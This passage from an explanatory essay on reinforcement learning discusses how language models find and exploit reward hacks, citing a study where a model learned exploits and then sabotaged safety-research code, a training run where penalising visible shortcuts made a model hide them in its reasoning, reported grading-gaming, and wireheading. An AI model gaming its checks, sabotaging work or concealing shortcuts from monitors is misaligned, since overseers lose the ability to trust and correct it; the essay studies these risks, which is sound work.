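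In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about possible exploits, either in its prompt or through additional training documents, and then trained it in real coding environments that were open to those exploits. The model learned to use them and also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. The experiment was not designed to test whether the model would have found an exploit unaided.

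The most recent case, described in Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), is a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. At 11.2%, silent shortcuts were already common before the change, so training had plenty of examples to reinforce. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

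In all four cases, the main idea or its ingredients had probably appeared in the model's training data before reinforcement learning. None resembles the Q\*bert bug, which no human player had shown the agent. This may partly reflect what developers look for, since a familiar trick is easier to notice than one nobody has described.

### A brake on some strategies and a shortcut to others

Limited exploration could make extreme behaviour less likely. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, mentions in passing that practical algorithms may be unlikely to try wireheading (taking control of the reward signal). If such a plan takes many unusual steps and brings no reward until the last one, training may never sample it, even if it would score very highly on the objective.

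In the one-in-a-million example, this protection is fragile because it depends on the number of answers in the run, whether the trick works across many tasks, and whether simpler tricks earn rewards along the way. At a KL weight of 0.001, the penalty would add almost no protection, because a reward of 1 would outweigh even a prior probability of one in 10^400. The protection would come almost entirely from the model never trying the plan.

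Pretraining makes a model more likely to try exploits that people have written about, so training is more likely to find them. Suppose that reading about a trick raises its probability from one in a million to one in a thousand. In a run the size of Zhou's, the model would then be as likely to try it in the first update as it would otherwise have been in the entire run. A language model can therefore be very quick to find an exploit that appears in its training data, even if it is poor at discovering ones that nobody has described.

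Larger groups of answers, partial credit and extra reward for rare successes all help a model find rare solutions, but they act on whatever the checker accepts. If the checker accepts an exploit, these methods make that exploit easier to find and keep too.
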